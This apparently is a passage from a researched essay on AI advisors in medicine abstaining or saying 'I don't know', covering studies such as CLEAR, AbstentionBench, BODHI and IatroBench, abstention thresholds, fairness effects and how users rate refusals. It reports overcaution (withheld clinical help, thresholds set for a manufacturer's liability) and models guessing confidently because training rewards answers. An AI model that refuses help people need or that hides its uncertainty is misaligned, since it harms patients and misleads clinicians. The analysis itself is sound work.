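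Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and abstain if the answers disagree. This would have caught the invented birthdays, since three attempts produced three different dates. However, ten attempts need roughly ten times the computing, and something has to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. Repetition can also miss an error that the model makes consistently. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. If eight of those answers had been 2, the advisor would have reported 80 percent agreement on a wrong answer.

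This method also conflicts with the easiest way to make an advisor's answers consistent, which is to turn down the model's randomness setting. The model then gives the same answer nearly every time, right or wrong, so agreement between samples is no longer informative. The advisor would need to draw its samples in the background with more randomness and show the user one steady answer.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. Developers train it on questions with known answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, carry internal signals of whether a problem can be solved, yet often fail to abstain when it can't. A probe could use these signals even when the model's text doesn't reflect them. Running a probe adds little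 computing, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. Developers also have to recheck the probe, and perhaps retrain it, after every model update.

Developers can also train the model itself to abstain, by rewarding it for saying "I don't know" when its answer would probably have been wrong. The Washington University retraining that Miller describes is a related method. This training requires many cases with known answers, and the model may then withhold help that a patient needs.

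Harm from withheld medical help is easy to overlook. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses IatroBench, a test for this harm that collected 3,600 responses from six leading models to 60 clinical scenarios. An automatic judge, itself a language model, detected no harm from omission in 73 percent of the responses that a physician rated as harmful. A manufacturer that relied on such a judge during training could make its advisor far too cautious without noticing. In 22 scenarios, the researchers presented the same facts once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's consultation, and the models gave different help. A hospital should therefore test for excessive caution using questions worded the way its own staff would ask them.

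The fifth method leaves the model unchanged and adds a procedure that checks for missing information. Before an advisor suggests a vancomycin dose, for example, ordinary software can check that the record contains the patient's weight and a recent kidney test, and withhold the suggestion if either is absent. The rule gives the same result every time and needs no confidence score. However, someone has to write and maintain such rules for every task, and the rules can't detect when the model is wrong about a patient whose record is complete. A more flexible version uses a second prompt to ask the model what is missing, but this takes longer and again depends on the model's judgement.

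### When the right answer is missing

Medical exams test whether a model can pick the right option from a list that almost always includes it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the right option. They drew 1,200 questions from each of three collections: Indian medical entrance exams, US licensing exam questions, and the Clinical Challenges from *JAMA* and its sister journals, which describe complicated real cases and ask what the doctor should do next. They tested 15 open-weight models on all the questions and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on 400 from each collection.

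The researchers varied the number of wrong options from one to three or four. In some versions, they replaced the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and counted that choice as correct. In another experiment, they offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know". They instructed the models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every other option, and "I don't know" if they were too uncertain to make a diagnosis.

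On the *JAMA* cases with three wrong options, the models picked the right answer 52.5 percent of the time when it was present. When it was absent, they chose "None of the above" 26.0 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from picking at random among the four options. As the number of wrong options rose from one to three, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 90.0 to 78.5 percent, and its rate of choosing "None of the above" fell further, from 83.8 to 50.7 percent.

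Changing the wording to "I don't know" cut GPT-5.2's abstentions on these cases to about 25 percent, and "I need assistance" cut them to 20 percent. Guo and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to admit uncertainty. A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that a model that can rule out all three options has good reason not to say "I don't know".

The experiment with both phrases addresses that objection, and its results are worse. On the *JAMA* cases, the models chose "I don't know" 5 percent of the time on average and a wrong option 71 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1 percent of cases in every collection.

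According to the paper's summary, merely offering "I don't know" also increases wrong choices, but this holds only for some models and some questions. For GPT-5.2, wrong choices rose by 3 percentage points on the *JAMA* cases and fell by 2 on the US exam. With 400 questions in each collection, changes of that size may be due to chance. Only four of the 17 models shifted towards "I don't know" in the expected way.

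### Does the problem grow with model size?

Guo and colleagues define the humility deficit as the difference between how often a model picks the right answer when it is among the options and how often it abstains when that answer is missing. They conclude that the deficit worsens as models grow, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows the *JAMA* cases with three wrong options, with the deficit calculated by subtraction. B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

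| Model | Right answer chosen when present | "None of the above" chosen when right answer absent | Humility deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
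| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

The deficit grows with model size in the Gemma and Llama families and hardly changes in Qwen 3. It is more than 11 points smaller in GPT-5.2 than in the older GPT-4o. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in the paper's results it had the highest rate on these cases.

The deficit is also a poor measure of caution. The smallest Llama model has almost no deficit because it does about as well as chance on both tasks. The 70B model does better on both but has a deficit of 35.5 points, because accuracy improved more than abstention. A buyer should look at accuracy and abstention separately. The larger model in each pair abstains more often than the smaller one, but still far too rarely for a doctor to rely on it.

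The test may exaggerate the problem, because a doctor seldom gives an advisor three wrong diagnoses to choose from, and an advisor that writes freely could suggest another. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that clinical work is more open-ended than multiple choice. They also judged each model only by its chosen answer. A threshold on the underlying probabilities, which they did not examine, might have caught some of the errors.

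### Reasoning can help or hurt

Guo and colleagues also asked each model to write out its reasoning before choosing. With three wrong options, this raised the average rate of choosing "None of the above" by 8.5 percentage points on the Indian exams, 4.0 on the US exam and 2.4 on the *JAMA* cases. It did little to improve average accuracy, and it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the *JAMA* cases by 13.2 points.

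In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect when the reasoning came from training. They tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, such as those with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training a model to reason made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers train such models most directly.

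The two results are compatible. A prompt that asks for reasoning can help an existing model detect that no option fits. Reasoning training commonly rewards a correct final answer, and if it gives no credit for abstaining, it creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it suggests buyers should be wary when a manufacturer offers a "reasoning" version of its advisor as the safer choice.

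*AbstentionBench* dates from June 2025 and covers only models available by then. *CLEAR* includes both GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5.2, which Guo and colleagues call the state of the art at the time of their investigation. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o, which suggests that old results can make newer products look worse than they are, at least when the option reads "None of the above".

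### BODHI and the 735 pauses

BODHI is the best-known attempt to build a procedure around a language model for use in medicine. The letters of its name stand for virtues such as humility and an inquiring attitude. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, sets out the idea. It opens with a fictional advisor that puts the probability of fluid in a 78-year-old's lungs at 72 percent, then tells the doctor that it learned mostly from younger patients.

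*An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan et al., 2026) describes the working version. The procedure breaks the model's uncertainty about a case into parts specific to the task, then applies rules that limit how the model may respond. The project's page, MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, lists four kinds of response: proceed and monitor, consider alternatives, ask for clarification, or escalate to a human expert. The tested version works through prompts, so a developer can add it to an existing model without retraining.

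The rules depend on how the procedure classifies a case, and descriptions of this differ. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues use the complexity of the case and the harm that a mistake could do. The project page refers to uncertainty and harm in one place and to complexity and the model's confidence in another. The difference matters for a case such as a standard chemotherapy dose, which is simple but where a mistake could be fatal. A rule based on possible harm would require extra care, while one based on complexity and confidence could let the model proceed if its confidence is high.

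MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* describes a component called the Epistemic Virtue Score, which is meant to keep a model's confidence in check. The model estimates its own certainty, and the score moderates that estimate according to the uncertainty and complexity of the case. If confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can flag the mismatch, request a particular test or part of the patient's history, or recommend a specialist. The article describes the score only in words. A buyer would need the formula and evidence that low scores go with errors, because a check based on the model's own estimate can also be overconfident.

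Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 written cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, and ran each case five times on each of two models. With BODHI, 73.5 percent of GPT-4o-mini's responses contained appropriate clarifying questions, compared with none without it. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share rose from 7.8 to 97.3 percent. Popular accounts give the main result as GPT-4o-mini pausing in 735 of 1,000 clinical cases, but the 1,000 were responses to 200 cases. Asking a clarifying question is also different from abstaining, since a response can ask for a blood test and recommend a treatment in the same paragraph.

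Five runs of one case provide less information than single runs of five different cases. If the runs mostly agree, the standard error of the 73.5 percent figure is about 3 percentage points, rather than the 1.4 that 1,000 separate cases would give. The reported effect sizes, some above 10 standard deviations, also call for caution. They seem to compare the improvement with the small differences between runs, but hospitals need to know how it compares with the much larger differences between patients.

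A count of pauses also doesn't show how many were needed. An advisor that asked a question every time would get the highest possible count, 1,000. Suppose essential information was missing in 400 of the 1,000 responses. If the 735 pauses included all 400, the advisor asked 335 unnecessary questions. If the pauses fell at random, it missed about 106 of the 400 cases and asked about 441 unnecessary questions. In the worst case, it asked in all 600 complete cases and missed 265 of the incomplete ones.

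According to the project page, the models should ask "nearly always". That may be reasonable for HealthBench Hard, but a clinic also sees many routine patients whose records are complete. The other results don't establish how useful the questions were. GPT-4o-mini's overall quality score rose by only 2.2 points, against 16.6 for GPT-4.1-mini, even though both models asked far more questions than before. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* reports that communication scores fell by roughly 12 points in both models. The researchers attribute this to a benchmark that favours confident prose. They may be right, but a busy doctor may find such replies harder to use.

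Both models are old and small. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), a study of AI values, dates GPT-4o mini to July 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini to April 2025. Stronger models have long done better on the same kind of case. OpenAI reported HealthBench Hard scores of 0.0 percent for the full-sized GPT-4o and 31.6 percent for o3, one of its reasoning models. BODHI might help a newer model less if it already asks good questions, or more if it follows the rules better. The published test doesn't show which.

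*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) tests AI agents that use tools, and its design would show whether pauses are needed. It pairs each task in which the evidence contradicts the underlying model's beliefs with a matched task that has no conflict. An automatic judge then scores whether the agent identified the gap, tried to close it with a new tool call, and reported any remaining doubt.

A hospital can adapt this design by taking 100 complete past cases and deleting one essential fact, such as the kidney test, from a copy of each. If an advisor asks for the missing result in 90 of the incomplete copies and raises a question in 10 of the complete ones, it is detecting the gap. An advisor that asks in 90 of each would also seem humble if the hospital only counted pauses, but the doctor couldn't use its questions to tell which records are incomplete.

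## Does abstaining count as benevolent?

A manufacturer may design a dosing system that requests a missing kidney test instead of guessing a dose, either to protect patients or to protect itself from lawsuits. The doctor sees the same message in both cases, and it seems considerate towards the patient. Abstaining counts as benevolent if the manufacturer sets the threshold according to how much errors and abstentions harm the user. If it uses its own costs instead, the system may abstain too rarely or too often.

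### The case for yes

In May 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published "Can AI Say 'I Don't Know'?", an essay by Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour. It starts with a resident, a doctor still in training, who admits ignorance. Hospitals expect residents who are unsure about a laboratory result to say so, ask for help and recheck the chart, because this honesty keeps patients safe. The essay argues that AI advisors should likewise flag missing or conflicting information, flag questions outside their area, and request human review when their confidence is low. CancerConnect's *When AI Can't Say "I Don't Know"* summarises the argument for patients.

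Abdulnour holds clinicians to the same standard in NEJM Group's *NEJM Interview*, which concerns undue confidence in doctors as well as machines. Celi is also the senior author of the BODHI study (Medical Economics, 2026), so the essay recommends the kind of design that his own group builds.

Abstaining looks benevolent partly because it can spare users an error they would not notice. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, described language models that sounded certain and revealed their limits only when challenged. One spoke of a false sense of security when the model's answer matched the trainee's own. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

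Sometimes the question itself contains a mistake. NEJM Clinician describes 300 written cases that contained a deliberately invented clinical detail. According to Monnerat, in *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*, the models accepted the false detail 50 to 82 percent of the time. A doctor who accidentally copies a result from another patient's record could therefore get fluent advice based on it, with no warning on the screen.

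Even a few abstentions can protect users. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a system classified 1,000 images and got 34 wrong. A rule based on the system's uncertainty withheld 18 answers, 12 of which were wrong. If an error counts as a loss of 10 and an abstention as a loss of 1, the rule prevented losses of 120 and added losses of 18. The other 22 errors still got through, so users could not treat the remaining answers as safe.

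Abstaining also puts the manufacturer at a disadvantage, because a product that answers everything looks more useful in a sales demonstration. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know". Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) similarly criticizes medical benchmarks for rewarding exam-style final answers and neglecting the handling of uncertainty. A manufacturer that accepts this disadvantage for the sake of its users is benevolent in Mayer and colleagues' sense of the word.

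### Goodwill or just competence and honesty?

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that abstaining shows goodwill. Declining the right cases takes ability, because the advisor needs a confidence score that separates its good answers from its bad ones. Saying "I don't know" when it is true is honest, and honesty is part of integrity. Schuster quotes two computer scientists who observe that people often call an expert wise for preferring silence to a mistake, which praises the expert's judgement more than her kindness.

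The sceptic is right that abstaining takes ability and integrity, but neither determines where the threshold should be. Suppose two manufacturers sell the same model with the same well-calibrated confidence scores. One lets it answer at 60 percent confidence and displays that figure. The other makes it abstain below 90 percent. The products are equally able and honest, but their manufacturers give different weight to the harm from a wrong suggestion, and benevolence can affect that choice. This benevolence is the manufacturer's, so the argument does not depend on whether a machine can be benevolent.

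### Abstaining and suspending judgement

Philosophers have long discussed a human counterpart of abstention called suspension of judgement. It is a third stance towards a question, alongside believing an answer and disbelieving it. Schuster asks how closely abstaining systems resemble this human stance.

People sometimes have a positive reason to suspend judgement. If a lottery is fair, for example, nobody can say whether a particular ticket will win. More often, they lack enough evidence for any answer. Schuster matches positive reasons with outliers, since being unlike the training data is itself a reason to abstain. She matches insufficient evidence with ambiguous cases. The match is loose, because one of her examples of a positive reason is a cup on the border between blue and green, which seems much like an ambiguous tumour.

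She then distinguishes two ways to build an abstaining system. In an attached system, one part answers the question "Is this tumour malignant?" and a separate part checks whether the answer is certain enough to give. A merged system learns to abstain during training, so abstaining is one of its possible answers, along with "malignant" and "benign".

Schuster prefers merged systems, mainly because they respond to the original question, as a person who suspends judgement does. In an attached system, abstaining instead answers a separate question about certainty. A merged system also learns from data when to abstain, whereas an attached one usually follows a rule that a programmer wrote.

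Merged systems can also give better explanations, because they can identify the features that led them to abstain. In one experiment Schuster describes, researchers scrambled the labels on a tenth of the training images and added a smudge to each. The system learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map showed that the smudge was the reason. An attached system could report only that its confidence was too low, perhaps with the probability of each answer.

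Developers can train a merged system by labelling some examples "abstain", but Schuster thinks this makes abstention just another answer. She finds a closer parallel to suspending judgement in systems trained without that label, which learn to abstain because training penalises an abstention less than an error.

These are good reasons to prefer merged systems if the aim is a machine that resembles a careful thinker, but a buyer who wants to judge benevolence has a reason to prefer attached ones. In either type, somebody decides how much an error counts. A hospital can read and change that decision in an attached system, where it is set as a threshold. In a merged system the decision is part of the training, so the hospital may have to ask the manufacturer what it was, and changing it usually means retraining the system.

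### When the manufacturer's costs differ from the user's

Suppose the user's loss is 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention, which takes the doctor's time and leaves the risk that she gets the case wrong herself. By Chow's rule, the user's threshold is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The manufacturer also loses 1 from an abstention, because the product seems less useful. If it loses 50 in liability from each error, its threshold is 1 − 1/50, or 0.98. If it loses only 2, because it earns money from answers and rarely pays for mistakes, its threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

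The manufacturer that fears liability withholds answers that the user would want. If a wrong answer means a loss of 10 for the user and 50 for the manufacturer, then at 95 percent confidence the expected loss from answering is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the user and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for the manufacturer. The user would prefer an answer, because an abstention means a loss of 1 for them, but the manufacturer abstains.

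The manufacturer that earns from answers guesses too often. At 60 percent confidence, the expected loss from an answer is 4 for the user but only 0.8 for the manufacturer, so the manufacturer answers. On questions with two possible answers, an advisor with a confidence threshold of 0.5 never abstains.

The table applies the three thresholds to 1,000 invented yes-or-no cases. The advisor is well calibrated, and its confidence is 99 percent on 500 of the cases, 95 percent on 200, 80 percent on 200 and 60 percent on 100.

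| Threshold | Whose costs set it | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A manufacturer that earns from answers | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 0.9 | The user | 700 | 15 | 2.1% | 450 |
| 0.98 | A manufacturer that fears liability | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 550 |

A buyer who compared only selective risk would choose the threshold of 0.98, although the user's own threshold of 0.9 is better for the user. At 0.98, the system avoids 10 more errors but also withholds 190 more correct answers.

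Abstaining can serve the user's interest or the manufacturer's. On the 300 cases with a confidence of 80 or 60 percent, the user and the manufacturer that fears liability both want the advisor to abstain, so a doctor who saw only those cases would learn nothing about the manufacturer's motives. The doctor would learn more from the 200 cases at 95 percent, where the manufacturer has to choose between the user's interest and its own.

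The example also complicates the advice to favour manufacturers that accept liability. Liability brings the two thresholds together only if it makes an error about as many times worse than an abstention for the manufacturer as it is for the user, which in this example is 10 times. A manufacturer that pays heavily for wrong answers but nothing for the harm that follows an abstention has a reason to make its system abstain too often.

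### Who does the extra work?

The comparison with a resident has a weakness, because a resident who says "I don't know" usually keeps working on the case. She calls a specialist, rereads the chart and comes back with an answer. An advisor that abstains leaves this work to the doctor. It may also leave the doctor with the blame if the patient is harmed, since the manufacturer can say that its product gave no advice.

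The extra work can be considerable. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* describes a system that was right on 93.33 percent of all cases. When it answered only the 70 percent it was most confident about, it was right on at least 95 percent of them. Out of 1,000 cases, it would refer 300 to people and remove about 32 errors from its answers. If each error counts as a loss of 10 and each abstention as a loss of 1, users would avoid a loss of about 317 but take on a loss of 300, so they would gain almost nothing. This system needed more than nine abstentions for each error it removed, compared with 1.5 for the brain scan system.

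One reply is that the doctor was already responsible for the decision. A wrong suggestion that looks finished may also take more of her time than an abstention, once someone discovers the mistake. Passing her the case is therefore not selfish in itself, but it becomes selfish if the manufacturer counts what it saves in liability and ignores her time.

Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, recommends deciding who reviews the cases a system flags, and how quickly. A hospital can do this before it buys the advisor, and can ask for a lower fee if abstentions exceed the manufacturer's promised rate. Paying only for answers would go too far, because it would give the manufacturer a reason to move the threshold towards 0.5.

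### When nobody else can help

The penalty of 1 for an abstention assumes that someone competent takes over. UCSF CODEX's *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants* warns that AI is quickly becoming the front door to health care. For a person who can't see a doctor, an abstention may mean no help at all. The penalty should then be much higher than in a hospital, and the confidence threshold for answering should be lower.

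Even a flawed answer can do some good. On a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog, a resident describes a patient who received a dramatic recommendation from a chatbot about a mildly abnormal test result. The recommendation lacked clinical context, but it led the patient to look at the results and raise them with a doctor. If the chatbot had abstained, that conversation might not have happened.

Abstaining can also deprive doctors of useful advice. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised study of 92 clinicians in which those who used ChatGPT-4 as well as their normal resources did better on five complex written cases than those who used the normal resources alone.

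An advisor can withhold a recommendation and still tell the user what it can conclude, what information is missing and what to do next. *CURE-AI*, a proposal for how clinical systems should express uncertainty, gives the example of an advisor that reports that a patient probably has high blood sugar but pauses its treatment recommendation because 12 hours of data from the patient's glucose monitor are missing. It then asks the user to synchronise the monitor before giving any insulin.

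When a system abstains, the next step it suggests has to be possible for the person reading it. If a patient's monitor is broken, telling them to synchronise it is useless, and they need to know which symptoms require urgent care. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues distinguish humility that supports collaboration from hesitation that makes a system less useful in the clinic. An abstention with a workable next step is the first kind, and it matters most for people who have nobody else to ask.

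### Patients who benefit less from abstention

An abstention rule can help patients on average and still do little for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading clues. One task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent for the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

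In another task, recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell as the model abstained more. That group tended to be blond men, who made up less than 1 percent of the training images.

The medical task was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often drain this fluid through a tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube or other device. These patients may need the diagnosis most because nobody has treated them yet. As the model abstained more, accuracy for this group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

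Abstention fails these patients because the model is often confident when it is wrong about them. Jones and colleagues score each answer by the model's confidence, making the score negative if the answer is wrong. Abstaining removes the scores closest to zero. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the model abstains whenever a score is within half a standard deviation of zero.

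| | Well-served group | Badly served group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 90% | 40% |
| Cases declined | 18% | 37% |
| Accuracy on cases answered | 95% | 36% |

The advisor declines twice as many cases in the badly served group, and its remaining answers there become less accurate because abstaining removes 44 percent of the right answers but only 33 percent of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50 percent and lowers it if it starts below.

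They chose data with misleading clues, and strengthened the clue in the X-ray collection, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary products. But large differences in accuracy also occur without such changes. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* cites a test in which performance at detecting fluid around the lung was 10.7 to 11.6 percent lower for Black patients than the average across groups.

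Unequal abstention may also be unlawful. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine UK law using examples from outside medicine, loan applications and predictions of reoffending. They argue that abstention means people from under-represented groups more often get a slower and less consistent decision from an unaided human. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

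An organisation defending its abstention rule would have to explain why a less harmful alternative would not be enough, such as recalibrating the model, using separate thresholds for different groups or showing the answer with a warning. It would also need evidence that the humans who take over make fewer errors. Sargeant and colleagues cite research finding that most decisions by lenders to overrule a model were either no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. Doctors may do better than lenders, but a hospital should check this for each group of patients.

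Abstaining more often for a group is better than giving its members bad advice if the advisor really is less reliable for them and a competent doctor takes over, but this is a poor excuse for a manufacturer to leave the model as it is. Jones and colleagues retrained their models to reduce the error in whichever group had the largest error, and abstention then improved accuracy for the worst groups as well. This method needs training data that record which group each case belongs to. Broader data would help too. MIT News reports Celi's concern that many medical models are trained on US data and leave out other perspectives.

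*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) offers another way to avoid penalising small groups. When an advisor has little evidence about a small group, it uses evidence from larger groups that its members also belong to. It abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. This gives small groups more answers, but it could mislead the doctor if the disease behaves differently in the small group. The hospital would still need to check that group's results separately.

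### How to test an abstention rule for benevolence

A buyer can calculate how many times worse than an abstention a threshold implies an error is, using 1 ÷ (1 − threshold). A threshold of 0.95 implies that an error is 20 times worse, and a threshold of 0.98 implies 50 times. The hospital can ask its clinicians whether that ratio is right for their patients. If they would say 10, the manufacturer should explain why it chose 0.98. If it cites legal advice, that would suggest it chose the threshold to protect itself.

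The hospital can check whether the advisor offers a next step by reading 100 abstentions from a trial period and counting how many include a step the user could have taken at the time. A message that recommends a specialist should not count if it appeared at three in the morning in a clinic without one.

The same trial can show who bears the extra work if staff record how many minutes each abstention takes and who handles it. A manufacturer that says its rule protects patients should be willing to discuss ways to help, such as contributing to reviewers' pay or improving the advisor on the cases it declines most often.

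It is harder to find out whether a manufacturer would keep the rule if it weren't liable for errors, but contracts can provide evidence. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same advisor to two similar hospitals. It sets the threshold at 0.98 in the hospital where it pays for harm from wrong advice, and at 0.8 in the one where the doctors carry the whole risk. An error hurts a patient equally in both hospitals, so unless the staff or the patients differ, the manufacturer's own costs probably explain the gap. A buyer can ask what thresholds and liability terms the manufacturer has agreed elsewhere, and should also ask whether the threshold changes when the manufacturer earns money from each answer.

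## Telling the user that the system has abstained

A manufacturer that sets an abstention threshold must also decide what the doctor sees when a case falls below it. The message can say that the system abstained, give the reason, show the withheld suggestion or propose a next step, in any combination.

If the system abstains by leaving the screen blank, the doctor can't tell the abstention from a slow connection or, worse, from an all-clear. For example, a program that warns about dangerous drug combinations also shows nothing when it finds none. Telling the doctor that the system has abstained removes this ambiguity and should make her look harder at the case. She may also trust the system more if she sees that it withholds advice when it is uncertain.

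Giving a reason for the abstention lets the user judge whether it was sensible. If the system reports that the patient's weight is missing, she can enter it, and if it reports that the training data included few similar patients, she knows to consult a colleague. Showing the withheld suggestion gives her more information but may also lead her to rely on it, which the abstention was meant to prevent. Suggesting a next step is meant to keep her from turning to a less careful source.

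### Announcing an abstention without the prediction

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the effects of announcing an abstention and withholding the prediction, using wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. Motion-triggered cameras take these pictures, most of which contain no animal. An AI system sorts all but about 1 percent of them alone and leaves the rest to a person, which the researchers call deferring.

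The researchers recruited 198 people online and asked each to judge whether 80 of the deferred images contained an animal. Every participant saw 20 images with each version of the message. The AI's own predictions were right for exactly half of the 80 images, no better than chance.

| Version | Example of the message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Only the image number | 58.4% |
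| Announcement only | "AI model deferred." | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | "AI model predicts no animal present." | about 56% |
| Both | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present." | about 59% |

Telling users that the system had deferred, without revealing its prediction, gave the best result. Accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points higher than with no message, calculated from averages in the paper. That would mean about 35 more correct answers per 1,000 deferred images.

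Showing the prediction did harm because wrong predictions influenced people more than right ones. Compared with no message, showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI got right but lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9 percent, on images the AI got wrong. That is worse than guessing.

People and the AI tended to find the same images difficult. Without any message, participants already agreed with the AI on 69.6 percent of the images it got right but only 44.9 percent of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more people's answers than a correct one. Participants were also easier to influence when unsure. Seeing the prediction raised their agreement with the AI by 11.6 points when their confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high.

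Bondi and colleagues think the announcement helped because it led people to conclude that the image was hard, so they concentrated more. The researchers did not record how long people took, so this is a guess. Participants also saw all four versions mixed together, without knowing that the AI had deferred on every image. Some may have relaxed when no notice appeared, which would exaggerate the benefit of the notice. The researchers doubt that the results will hold for other data, other uses of AI or other levels of expertise. The announcement also helped both of the wildlife experts who did the same task, although the other effects differed slightly.

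### When to reveal the withheld suggestion

Whether to hide the AI's prediction depends on how often it would have been right. If the gain of 5.1 points and the loss of 8.7 points applied generally, showing the prediction would improve accuracy only if it was right more than 63 percent of the time (8.7 ÷ 13.8). In the full set of test images, the AI was right on 57.7 percent of those it deferred, so hiding its prediction would have been the better choice.

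By contrast, a medical advisor with a threshold of 0.9 may withhold many suggestions that have an 80 percent chance of being right. On the same figures, showing those suggestions would raise accuracy by about 2.3 points. Results from laypeople looking for zebras are a poor guide to how doctors choose doses, but the calculation shows why a hospital should check how good its own advisor's withheld suggestions are before copying the best message from the wildlife experiment.

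One compromise is to reveal the suggestion only after the doctor has recorded her own view. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which asking people to commit to a judgement before seeing an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Recording a view first takes extra time, so it may suit a cancer diagnosis better than a routine prescription.

### How people rate an assistant that refuses

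A message that improves decisions may still annoy the people who read it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported how 599 US adults rated an AI assistant that sometimes refused to answer. Each participant saw 18 general-knowledge questions, such as whether spicy food causes ulcers, with answers that the researchers had prepared, half of them true and half false.

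One group saw no refusals, and the other four groups saw either two or four. An unexplained refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question." An explained refusal added that the assistant had found conflicting information or too little relevant information.

| Response | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| True answer | about 3.8 |
| False answer | about 3.0 |
| Explained refusal, two in 18 questions | 1.9 |
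| Explained refusal, four in 18 questions | 1.4 |
| Bare refusal | 1.2 |

Participants rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for true ones, yet found the false answers much more satisfying than refusals. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such satisfaction ratings may teach it to guess. Explanations clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the improvement with four refusals was small enough to be due to chance.

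Participants disliked single refusals, but their ratings of the assistant as a whole did not differ reliably between the five groups. They rated it on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and their intention to use it again. These ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score, so the results can't show whether, for example, refusing makes an assistant seem colder but more honest. Nahar and colleagues note that the lack of a reliable difference agrees with an earlier experiment, in which people rated a system that withheld uncertain predictions as no less competent or trustworthy.

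People who strongly prefer definite answers were an exception. They rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they may be among the users who most need the system to abstain.

#### Failure or integrity?

After the questions, participants said how far they agreed that a refusal by an AI system is a sign of failure, and how far it is a sign of integrity. The averages were 2.99 and 3.03 on a five-point scale. (The researchers reverse-coded the integrity question, but reversing 3.03 gives 2.97, so the direction hardly matters.)

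Participants disagreed a lot around these averages. The standard deviations were 1.35 and 1.31, not far below the 1.41 expected if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the five points. Many participants therefore had a definite opinion, and the opinions roughly cancelled out. Those who had seen explained refusals viewed refusals less negatively afterwards, by about a third of a point, than those who had seen unexplained ones.

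#### Do refusals make the other answers more credible?

Nahar and colleagues found that people rated an assistant's answers as equally accurate whether or not it sometimes refused to answer, so occasional refusals did not add the credibility a manufacturer might hope for.

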